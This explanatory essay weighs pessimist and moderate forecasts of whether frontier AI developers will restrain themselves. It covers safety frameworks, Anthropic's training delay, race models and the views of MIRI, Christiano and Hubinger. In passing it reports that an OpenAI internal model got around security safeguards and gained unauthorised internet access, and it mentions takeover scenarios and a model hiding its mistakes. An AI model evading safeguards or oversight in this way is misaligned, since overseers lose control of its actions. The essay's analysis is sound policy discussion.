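# Will AI developers hold back? Pessimist and moderate forecasts against the record

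## What restraint means and who is expected to show it

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they compete hard with one another. Several of them have warned that such models could help people build biological weapons or carry out large cyberattacks, or could escape their makers' control. If one company's tests suggest that a new model may be dangerous while its rivals keep developing theirs, it can hold the model back and fall behind, or go ahead and trust its precautions. People who consider catastrophic risk from AI a serious concern disagree about which it will do. Pessimists expect competition to override caution whenever caution would put a developer at a disadvantage. Moderates expect developers to accept some real losses or delays for safety without being forced to, though few moderates think this will be enough.

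### The developers and what they compete for

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, whose chief executive Dario Amodei is a former OpenAI researcher, makes Claude. Google DeepMind makes Gemini, Meta makes the Muse models, and Elon Musk's xAI (SpaceXAI in some recent reports) makes Grok. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind. They include the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot. The research organisation Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of 2026 trailed the best closed ones by four months on average.

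Being first matters a great deal to these companies. In late 2022, OpenAI heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, according to four people familiar with the matter cited in *Anthropic v. OpenAI*, a June 2026 Reuters report carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to fast-track a competing product, and the company released ChatGPT two weeks later. The two firms later raced for investors too. Many advisers expected OpenAI to take the first steps towards a stock-market listing, but Anthropic filed on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI followed a week later. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Its value reached $2 trillion that day and later settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

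Leads in capability are short. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of how well language models perform, for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI reports that no model since has led for as long. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. At that rate, a leader that holds back a finished model for two months should expect to be overtaken. But each new leader is now only a fairly small step ahead, so a company that falls behind can hope to regain the lead a few months later, and capability is only part of what customers pay for.

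Developers also compete for staff and customers, and caution can help them do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. After a few had done so, he writes, the other companies almost always took more interest in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that the commercial race to the bottom is also "very real". This is his own account, and he has an obvious stake in it.

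### Degrees of restraint

"Restraint" covers acts that require very different sacrifices from a developer. The table lists six, roughly from the smallest sacrifice to the largest, using the example of an invented developer, Calder, whose newest model is worryingly good at biology.

| Degree of restraint | Invented example | What Calder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing test results | Calder releases the model on schedule, with a report admitting that it helped novices through some steps of growing a pathogen. | Staff time and some good publicity |
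| Adding safeguards | Calder releases it on schedule with a filter that blocks questions about pathogens, including some from honest biologists. | Computing power and a few irritated customers |
| Delaying a release | Calder keeps the finished model back for six weeks while engineers repair a filter that testers broke. | Six weeks of sales, and perhaps the lead |
| Limiting a release | Calder offers the model only to forty vetted laboratories. | Most of the market, for as long as the limit lasts |
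| Cancelling a release | Calder never sells the model and keeps its older one on the market. | Most of the return on an expensive training run |
| Halting training | Calder stops training the successor and will not restart until it understands why the model hid its mistakes. | Time in the race to the next generation |

The report in the first row is a system card, or model card, in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks when it publishes the model. The ordering is only approximate, because how much a developer gives up depends on how long a measure lasts as well as what kind it is. For example, a developer gives up less by halting training for three days than by limiting a release for half a year.

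Delaying, limiting and cancelling are forms of restraint on release, since the model already exists. Restraint on training means slowing or stopping the development or internal use of more capable models. A developer can show the first without the second. If Calder cancels its release but lets its engineers use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one, it gives up revenue while its capabilities keep advancing. This matters more as AI does more of the work of building AI. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Anthropic announced a small measure against it in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models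 more capable. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days for a significantly more powerful model.

News coverage of the same announcement shows how easily these degrees of restraint are confused. Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the company also postponed the general release of some other frontier models until its systems for catching misuse improve, while smaller-scale internal research continues. Some headlines reported a pause in releases and others a delay in training. Anthropic had done some of both,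 and a pessimist and a moderate would weigh the two quite differently.

The forecasts disagree about whether developers will show restraint when it means giving up time, revenue or competitive position they could otherwise have had. A pessimist can accept that companies will publish test results and install filters. A system card that delays nothing is therefore weak evidence for the moderates, while a long halt in training is strong evidence if the developer could have continued.

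### Rules written in advance

A company that waits until a dangerous model is finished before deciding what to do will have a strong incentive to find reasons to release it. Several developers have tried to commit themselves earlier by publishing a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December. The strongest promise such a policy can contain is a conditional pause, a commitment to stop training or release if a stated danger appears before stated safeguards are ready.

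The biological part of Anthropic's policy illustrates the basic rule. Testers measure what the model knows and can do in biology, then compare the results with a threshold fixed beforehand, such as the ability to assist in making dangerous weapons. Below the threshold, the company may release the model with its ordinary protections, which Anthropic labelled AI Safety Level 2, or ASL-2. Above it, the model needs a stricter set, ASL-3, which includes classifiers (programs that scan users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones) and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The company can release the model if those safeguards are ready, but otherwise a conditional pause requires it to wait. The rule is a heavy burden on the company only when it has to wait.

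A capability threshold can restrict training as well as release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires adequate safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and during development as well for models with "Critical" capability.

All of this depends on the test giving a clear answer, which it often doesn't. Anthropic (2026), announcing the third version of its policy, described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests that staff could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't good evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic says it has put the stricter safeguards in place anyway in such cases, which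 was feasible because, by its own account, the ASL-3 measures came at reasonable cost. It is much less certain that a company would treat an ambiguous result as cautiously if the required response were to stop training.

One remedy is to shift the burden of proof to developers. Amodei has floated a checkpoint system, described in NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*, in which a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold would need evidence of specific safety properties before developing it further or deploying it. An ambiguous result would then be enough to hold the model back, which it would not be under a rule that restricts only models shown to be dangerous.

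At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides how to apply the rule after an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations. OpenAI's framework also contains a competitor clause, which lets a developer change its safety requirements because of what rivals do.

### Chosen restraint and forced restraint

A delay supports the moderates' view only if the developer could have chosen not to delay. Sometimes the law removes that choice. Anthropic's announcement lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the European Union's AI Act as rules that have begun to require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that publishes a framework because of these laws is complying with them, even if it might have published one anyway. The joint pledges that developers made at the White House in 2023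 and in Seoul in 2024 were voluntary.

Law can discourage restraint too. In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint draws on the companies' own public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. Because the allegation concerns an agreement, it bears far more on developers who slow down together than on one that stops alone, though stopping alone gives rivals the largest advantage.

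Customers can reward restraint or punish it. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted use of its AI for military purposes. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal staff to stop using Claude. Desmarais (2026) recounts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War on 28 February, and that some users then boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude. Anthropic's refusal therefore lost it one very large customer to OpenAI and won it an unknown number of small ones. A developer that adds a safeguard because buyers insist on it does so voluntarily, but gives up little.

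Shortage of computing power is the hardest cause to see from outside. Calder, for example, might have a model that needs so much computing power that its chips can serve only a few hundred clients, and announce a limited release on safety grounds. The safety concern might be sincere, but Calder would have had to limit the release anyway. The blogger thezvi makes a similar point about Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. In his view, the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term sacrifice and at other times acts because it has to, for reasons that are not obvious.

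Halts that follow an accident are only partly voluntary. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. No law required the delay, but a company has pressing reasons of its own to stop after such an incident. Amodei described Anthropic's November delay as proactive, with no incident behind it. If that is right, Anthropic's delay was more clearly voluntary than OpenAI's.

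The cost of the six-week delay is harder to judge. Amodei wrote of "costly delays", and six weeks is nearly the median time that a model spends at the top of Epoch's index. Yet Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors could have been valuing caution, or they could have been reacting to a rumour from the weekend before, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. One morning's share price isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence of what the company lost to competitors.

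### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI made one of the earliest promises of restraint in its 2018 Charter, and that promise went further than any row in the table. OpenAI wrote that it worried about the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

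Taken at face value, this is a commitment to give up the race to a rival. OpenAI treated the commitment as serious. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists the clause, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns, as a way of aligning the company's incentives with a good outcome.

The trigger is hard to apply because no test measures a rival's chance of building AGI within two years, and experts who look at the same models give wildly different odds. The Charter also names no outside body to judge whether the rival is close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI and safety-conscious enough to deserve help. If an employee believed in 2026 that Anthropic met the description, OpenAI's leaders could dispute any of those judgements in good faith, and the employee would have no evidence that settled the matter. A capability threshold in a safety framework is ambiguous in borderline cases, but it at least refers to tests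 that a company can run on its own model.

In April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out a new statement of how OpenAI would operate, which did not mention stepping aside. Desmarais took this to mean that OpenAI will no longer do so. That inference is reasonable but not certain, because the company's website still carried the Charter, including the clause on stepping aside, as late as June. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and other developers to make sure that they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems "before proceeding further". He did not say how anyone would recognise such a period or who would decide that it was over.

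## The pessimist forecast that competition overrides caution

A pessimist would not expect OpenAI's leaders to honour a promise like the one in the Charter, or much good to come of it if they did. The best-known pessimists are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone if anyone built it with methods like today's. A reader can doubt this prediction and still share their view of how companies behave.

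The pessimist forecast contains two claims that people often treat as one. The no-restraint claim is that developers will not hold back when doing so would hurt them. The catch-up claim is that holding back would make little difference, because weaker developers would soon build the same thing. Either could be true alone. If every leading company stopped for two years and a straggler built the dangerous system in the third, only the catch-up claim would be true. If the leaders kept competing and caused a disaster while everyone else was thirty years behind, only the no-restraint claim would be true, because restraint by the leaders would have worked.

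### Why stopping might only buy time

Yudkowsky made the catch-up claim in 2022, as the fourth point in a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to be lethal. He argued that humanity can't simply decide not to build it, because the necessary chips are everywhere and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He predicted that two years after the leading actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. Restraint by all the powerful actors together "just delays this time limit", he wrote, and only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove it.

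The claim that developers will not hold back gets much less space there. Yudkowsky observed that some of the large, well-equipped laboratories were run by people who openly disdained talk of safety, and he named Facebook AI Research, part of what is now Meta. He was complaining about how little cooperation there was by 2022, not predicting that no developer would ever pause, and a long pause by OpenAI or Anthropic would not refute his fourth point.

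Soares raised the same worry in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses*, published on 31 October 2023, the day before the British government's AI Safety Summit. He described a case in which tests start to show danger, the companies announce that they cannot safely proceed, and small research groups turn out to be not far behind. He wanted governments to have a plan for that case, and he doubted that the companies could easily fix their problems in the time available.

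In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues roughly estimate how long others would take to reach today's frontier if the leading developers paused. They work on MIRI's technical governance team, so they are hardly neutral, but their numbers are not extreme. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next actor would probably take a couple of years. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows how long it would then take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence.

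The catch-up claim calls for measures that no company could put in place by being careful on its own. The agreement they propose would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips (about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices) outside a monitored facility. Some research into algorithms would also become illegal, since a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a treaty of this kind and want it soon. *Chapter 13* of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that more breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence.

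The catch-up claim is plausible, but the gaps measured today are an unreliable guide to what would happen after a halt, because today's leaders keep advancing and publish work that followers can use. Soares himself objects to companies publishing their ideas and model weights, since the public record helps others reconstruct a dangerous insight once someone has found it. A leader that stopped both training and publishing would give its followers less to copy, so it might gain more than six months. It might also gain less, if its frustrated engineers left for a rival that was still hiring.

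Yudkowsky and Soares also see value in a long delay. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the same companion, they suggest that eighty years without superintelligence might well be enough, citing the eighty years in which the world has kept nuclear weapons more or less under control. They object to a voluntary pause by one company because it would add only months, and they think the unsolved problem of controlling a superintelligence needs far longer.

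Developers' actions so far hardly test any of this. A test would need the leaders to stop close to a dangerous capability and stay stopped long enough for someone else to reach it. Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training is shorter than the four months by which Epoch AI found open-weight models trailing closed ones, and nobody claims that the delayed model would have been a superintelligence. The no-restraint claim is much easier to check, because every developer's decision about whether to stop tests it.

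A developer who accepts the catch-up claim has a reason not to hold back, which helps make the no-restraint claim true. Elon Musk said in June 2025 that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", and that he preferred to be a participant. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, that developers are scared of what they are a few years from building. He said they would like something to defuse the race but generally don't believe that anything can. Their reasons for carrying on, he said, include the thought that somebody else will do it anyway and the desire to make "tons of money". The catch-up claim is also very convenient for developers who wanted to build the system all along.

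### Why developers would keep going

Soares's 2023 post is mostly about written policies. The British government had asked seven companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, and he read six of the answers. He found none of them close to adequate and wrote that he would have given every company an F, but he thought some answers were much better than others, with Anthropic's the best and Meta's the worst.

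Soares mainly objected that the companies planned to keep building more powerful systems unless something went wrong, and that even the most conscientious gave only "vague conditions under which they'll stop scaling". He would have preferred developers to stay where they were unless they really needed to advance, and to say what would count as needing to. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as Amodei's later checkpoint idea does. Under the companies' default, the people who judge whether a danger is clear enough to stop for are the ones who would lose out by stopping. Soares still welcomed written pause conditions as a first step. He added that what companies told governments mattered less than what they did, and he wanted panels of independent actuaries to estimate the risk each company was running, so that nobody would have to take the company's word for it.

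The race was already under way when Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) took the argument to a general audience in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's description, many technology chief executives throw "caution to the wind" and scale up systems they don't understand. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* describes companies whose leaders voice concern about extinction but stay in a race to the bottom, with enormous incentives to continue and weak restraints.

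Yudkowsky and Soares think game theory only partly explains why AI companies race. In the game-theoretic account, each company would prefer that nobody raced, but races because the others will. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, describes an engineer who reasons that OpenAI will probably destroy the world with or without him, so he may as well take the salary. Yudkowsky and Soares see a grain of truth in this but call it "somewhat overdoing things". Their own explanation is closer to the sociology of a bad engineering culture.

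Part of the pessimists' explanation is that people in the field have grown used to frightening odds. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, and then stressed the 75 to 90% chance that everything goes fine. Bridge engineers aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Yudkowsky and Soares think even the 10 to 25% is too optimistic, like a contractor's assurance that his first bridge has at most a 20% chance of running into trouble. They suspect that many executives hold their stated fears only in the abstract and have never imagined the deaths in question. They also point to a selection effect. Some people in 2015 already worried that making superintelligence safe would be as hard as launching a rocket, but "None of them founded OpenAI." The founders had found a way to believe that it would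 work out.

Yudkowsky and Soares also cite competition as a reason careless companies don't simply fail. In *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page of the companion, they recall that Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and that managers at Boeing played down a flaw in the flight control system of the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Both firms remain giants in fiercely competitive industries. They place Anthropic on the same spectrum, as more cautious than its rivals but still reckless, and say it alters voluntary commitments at the last minute when it finds it can't meet them.

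This psychological account leads to different predictions from a purely competitive one, although both are pessimistic. If competition were the only problem, a developer with a comfortable lead would slow down and use some of that lead to work on safety. If the problem is that its leaders don't feel the danger, a comfortable lead won't help much, but a bad enough scare might. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that government leaders who expected to die would stop, whereas leaders who saw a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might well continue. A halt after an alarming accident would therefore count against the view that competition always wins, but much less against theirs.

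The account has some credibility because Yudkowsky and Soares knew many of the founders beforehand and mark their guesses as guesses. But they were explaining a race that had already begun, and their mix of normalised risk, wishful thinking, half-held beliefs and self-selection could explain almost any reckless industry. The bridge comparison also omits a developer's likely reply. An engineer who refuses to open an unsafe bridge removes the danger, but a developer who accepts the catch-up claim thinks the danger would be about as great if they refused, because someone else would build the system. Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, also in the companion, that it makes no difference who builds it, since nobody can yet make such a system do what its builders intend. A developer who rejects that engineering claim can still race in good conscience.

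The pessimists seem to have predicted developers' behaviour better than they explained the psychology behind it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post named after the book, Aaronson judges that many of the economic and geopolitical dynamics have gone as Yudkowsky warned, with companies "furiously racing each other" and discarding explicit commitments that got in the way. Aaronson presents this as a reason for readers who don't accept all of Yudkowsky's outlook to move some way towards it.

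Some insiders agree. Jacob Coxon, who spent three years on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on 8 September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing. Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views of his post within two days, which shows public alarm but is not evidence that he was right. The next day, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that the calls to slow down were coming from the people with the strongest incentives to keep racing. In that article, Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI replied that it was preparing safeguards that governments had yet to require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. A company that asks for rules in general but fights particular ones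 may be hypocritical or may think those rules are bad, but in either case asking to be slowed down requires little of it.

People with quite different views about the odds of survival also expect a race, or at least plan for one. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described a scenario in which AI systems take over. She assumed that companies would race to train the most powerful systems they could, without pausing before those systems became able to overpower humanity. An assumption is a weaker claim than a prediction, and Cotra's title made the takeover conditional on nobody taking specific countermeasures. Still, a careful writer in 2022 could treat racing as the natural starting assumption.

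Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave a less dramatic example in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Security experts at the major laboratories tell him that the Chinese government has probably penetrated their systems already, and that the laboratories don't adopt measures that might keep it out because doing so would slow them down against competitors. This is hearsay, but Kokotajlo is well placed to hear it. If it is accurate, competition has been overriding caution in decisions that outsiders wouldn't know were being made.

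### A model of the race

Soares and Yudkowsky argue mostly from character and incentives. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman expressed those incentives in a small mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Carl Shulman contributed to the paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a technical report in October 2013, and *AI & Society* published a version in 2016.

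Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e (enmity) is how much a team loses because a rival won instead. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

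Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could gain by changing only its own. The simplest case has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by D and chooses safety level s. The follower has two options.

- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower values that success at 1 − e, so the follower expects s(1 − e).
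- It can overtake. To make up for its lower capability it must take fewer precautions than the leader, by slightly more than D. It then wins and expects roughly s − D.

Overtaking pays when s − D is greater than s(1 − e). The s on each side cancels, which leaves se > D, or s > D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower, so it settles at s = D/e, or at 1 if D/e is larger than 1. With a lead of 0.2, the result depends heavily on enmity:

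| Enmity e | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 / 1 = 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.2 = 1 | 0% |

The leader wins in every row, and the follower may never do anything visibly reckless. Yet in the top row, the leader drops four-fifths of its precautions because the follower might overtake it. A longer lead reduces the risk, as lower enmity does. At e = 0.5, doubling the lead to 0.4 would cut the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%.

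The same rule holds with more than two teams, where D is the gap between the best two. To find out what happens on average, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little, so the danger falls. They then compare three states of knowledge. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

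| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra competitors make disaster much more likely in this model, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, at e = 0.5 and μ = 5, the chance of disaster falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

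In the model, knowledge is dangerous because it lets a leader see when a rival is close behind. Complete ignorance is always the safest state. Knowing everyone's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own when enmity is low and cutting corners gains a lot, but it can be more dangerous in other cases. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. That no longer describes the industry well, because developers now release models every few weeks and can see how they rank on public indexes.

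Safety advocates, Soares among them, want companies to report more about their AI systems, but in this model the risk can rise if rivals learn from a report how close the race is. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. A company can in principle publish its precautions without disclosing what its systems can do, but a system card that explains why a system is dangerous will usually reveal a good deal about its capabilities.

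### How far the model fits

The quantities in the model have no units, and nobody can measure the enmity between OpenAI and Anthropic on a scale from 0 to 1. The model is useful for showing which changes raise or lower safety, but those results depend on assumptions that only partly fit AI companies. Armstrong and colleagues mention some refinements, such as uncertain capabilities, enmities that vary between teams, and a race that unfolds over time.

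The assumption of a single prize fits the present market badly, because the lead changes often and a company that loses it can keep selling its older AI. In the theoretical model, this means low enmity and therefore more safety. But pessimists worry mainly about a later stage, when one company's AI might improve itself so quickly that nobody could catch up. There would then be a single prize, and coming second would be worth very little.

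Each team in the model also makes only one decision. Real developers decide again with every model, and they watch one another. If Calder delays a release and its rival does the same the next time, both may learn that they can safely hold back. If the rival takes advantage of the delay, Calder can stop holding back. Repeated decisions can therefore support caution that would collapse in a single round. Armstrong and colleagues likewise suggest that teams which trust one another could agree to move away from the equilibrium, although American developers who tried that now would have to consider the antitrust suit. Cooperation that depends on future rounds also weakens as soon as someone believes that the current round is the last.

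Another assumption is that every precaution slows a developer down. Some barely do, and customers like some of them. Suppose that precautions slowed a team down only above s = 0.5, halfway up the safety scale. In the worst row of the first table, where e = 1 and the lead is 0.2, the leader could then reach 0.5 without slowing down and use its lead to add another 0.2. The follower could not overtake, because it would have no speed left to gain by dropping precautions. The chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 30%. Research that makes precautions slow developers down less would therefore help even among bitter enemies. The remaining 30% comes from skipping the precautions that do slow a developer down, which are the ones the no-restraint claim is about.

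The model's last assumption is that a disaster is equally bad for everyone and that all the teams agree on how likely it is. But in a smaller disaster, such as a serious accident, the company whose AI caused it will suffer more than its competitors through lawsuits and lost customers. That gives it a private reason for care that the model leaves out. For the largest disasters, the important differences are in what the teams believe about the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think no team can win safely. If all the teams agreed with them, none would have a reason to race, so the race they describe requires competitors who underrate the danger.

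A variation that Armstrong and colleagues did not work out shows how much underestimating the risk can matter. It uses the safest row of the first table, with enmity e = 0.2 and a lead of 0.2, but both teams believe the chance of disaster is half what it really is. If the leader chooses complete safety, the follower expects a payoff of 0.8 from letting it win. Overtaking at a safety level of 0.8 carries a real risk of 20%, but the follower believes the risk is 10% and so expects 0.9. The leader therefore has to cut its precautions to stay ahead. The follower still has an incentive to overtake until the leader reaches s = 0.2, where the follower has no precautions left to cut. The true chance of disaster rises from 0 to 80%, even though the teams don't dislike each other much. Enmity would have to fall to 0.1 before complete safety returned.

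## The moderate forecast that developers will restrain themselves in part

Moderates do not assume that humanity will handle AI well. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), wrote *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) in reply to Yudkowsky's list of lethal difficulties. He agreed that not building powerful AI is a hard policy problem, because it needs international coordination of a kind that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much weaker. In 2019 he gave humanity about even odds of rising to a new challenge with very large stakes, and COVID lowered his confidence. He also didn't expect a clear warning. He thought companies would probably be able to build valuable products without solving the problem of controlling AI, so nothing would force them to solve it until it was too late.

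Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky about how much a delay can achieve. He expects AI that greatly speeds up research, including research on controlling AI, to arrive before AI that could overpower everyone, and he expects researchers to learn a lot from experiments and failures along the way. If he is right, a six-month delay near the dangerous stage would be far more useful than one in 2022. Partial restraint would then lower the risk even if the catch-up claim were largely true.

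### What scaling policies were supposed to achieve

Christiano's *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* came out in October 2023, a month after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy (RSP). "Scaling" means training larger models with more computing power. Christiano had helped refine and promote the idea of RSPs, and he expected even rough early versions to have three benefits.

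One expected benefit was urgency, since a company that has written down which safeguards its next dangerous model will need has a reason to start building them now. Anthropic's ASL-3 rules, for example, called for security good enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal a model's weights and even a state would have to spend heavily to do so. Security that strong takes a long time to build. The policies would also make a pause more likely if the safeguards weren't ready, because the company would already have said publicly when it should stop. And they would make regulation easier, since lawmakers could start from working procedures and from evidence that serious precautions are sometimes necessary.

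Christiano put the probability that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at well over 90%. He was less happy that the company could change its policy by publishing the change and getting its own board's approval, and he wanted independent oversight.

Christiano's boldest claim was that a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut the risk perhaps tenfold. A reader called this "wild", arguing that even perfect tests would probably gain only a few years, which might not be enough if the technical problem is very hard. He answered in the comments that he was "absolutely imagining international coordination to regulate AI development". He also expected people to work harder on safety during a long pause. With a $10 trillion industry at a standstill, he thought, the world might put in a thousand times as much effort as it would in a half-hearted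 attempt.

The tenfold figure is therefore an estimate of what a strict international system might achieve, and is weak evidence of what Anthropic's document would achieve alone. Christiano wrote that voluntary commitments are no substitute for regulation, because some developers won't adopt them and nobody will oversee them properly. He added that even after a tenfold cut, people could reasonably object to calling a company "responsible" if it was running a 1% risk of extinction. He worried most about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out, but he didn't estimate how likely that was. His post is therefore more useful for judging how much restraint might reduce risk than for predicting how much developers will restrain themselves.

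Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, conceded even more in 2023. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI more capable and on building more of the chips for it. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if advanced AI came soon and on something like the current path. He supported scaling policies as a compromise that people with other views could accept. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can agree that a company should stop if its model meets a stated test for danger, because they don't expect that to happen soon.

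Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. That is a good reason to read him carefully, since the compromise let both companies carry on for the time being. But he also wrote that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly end up stricter than anything companies impose on themselves, which a company's lobbyist would not normally volunteer.

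### How one company's stop could spread

A company that stops alone seems to hand the race to its rivals. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who helped to draft the RSP and had earlier worked at MIRI, explained why it might not in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) and in his replies to readers. One reader asked him whether it would be enough for a single company to pause when three to ten others were within a few months of the same capability. His answer works like this:

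1. The leader's model crosses a capability bar. The leader stops scaling until it can meet a stated safeguard, such as showing that it understands the model well enough to continue.
2. Its rivals keep training until they reach the same bar, and then they stop too.
3. Nobody can get further ahead by making models larger, so developers move money and staff into meeting the safeguard.
4. The first developer to meet it may continue, ahead of the others, until it reaches the next bar.

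Suppose that Calder, the invented developer, reaches the bar and stops in March, and its only rival does the same in July. By stopping first, Calder loses roughly its four-month lead, but it loses no more ground after July, however long the stop lasts. If there is also a third company with no such bar, Calder could lose ground without limit, and its directors will know that in March.

The first step works only if tests detect a dangerous capability in time. Hubinger distinguished tests of what a model could do if it tried from tests of whether it would try, and thought developers could already do the first kind reliably. A critic objected that people keep discovering ways to get more out of a finished model, for instance by giving it tools or getting it to reason step by step. A model that passes its tests could therefore become dangerous a few months later. Hubinger conceded that he had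 probably put his claim too strongly. He suggested that developers could keep their largest models mostly in-house, or share them only with partners whose tools they could check. That would limit what outsiders could do with the model, but a model used inside the company can still help build its successor.

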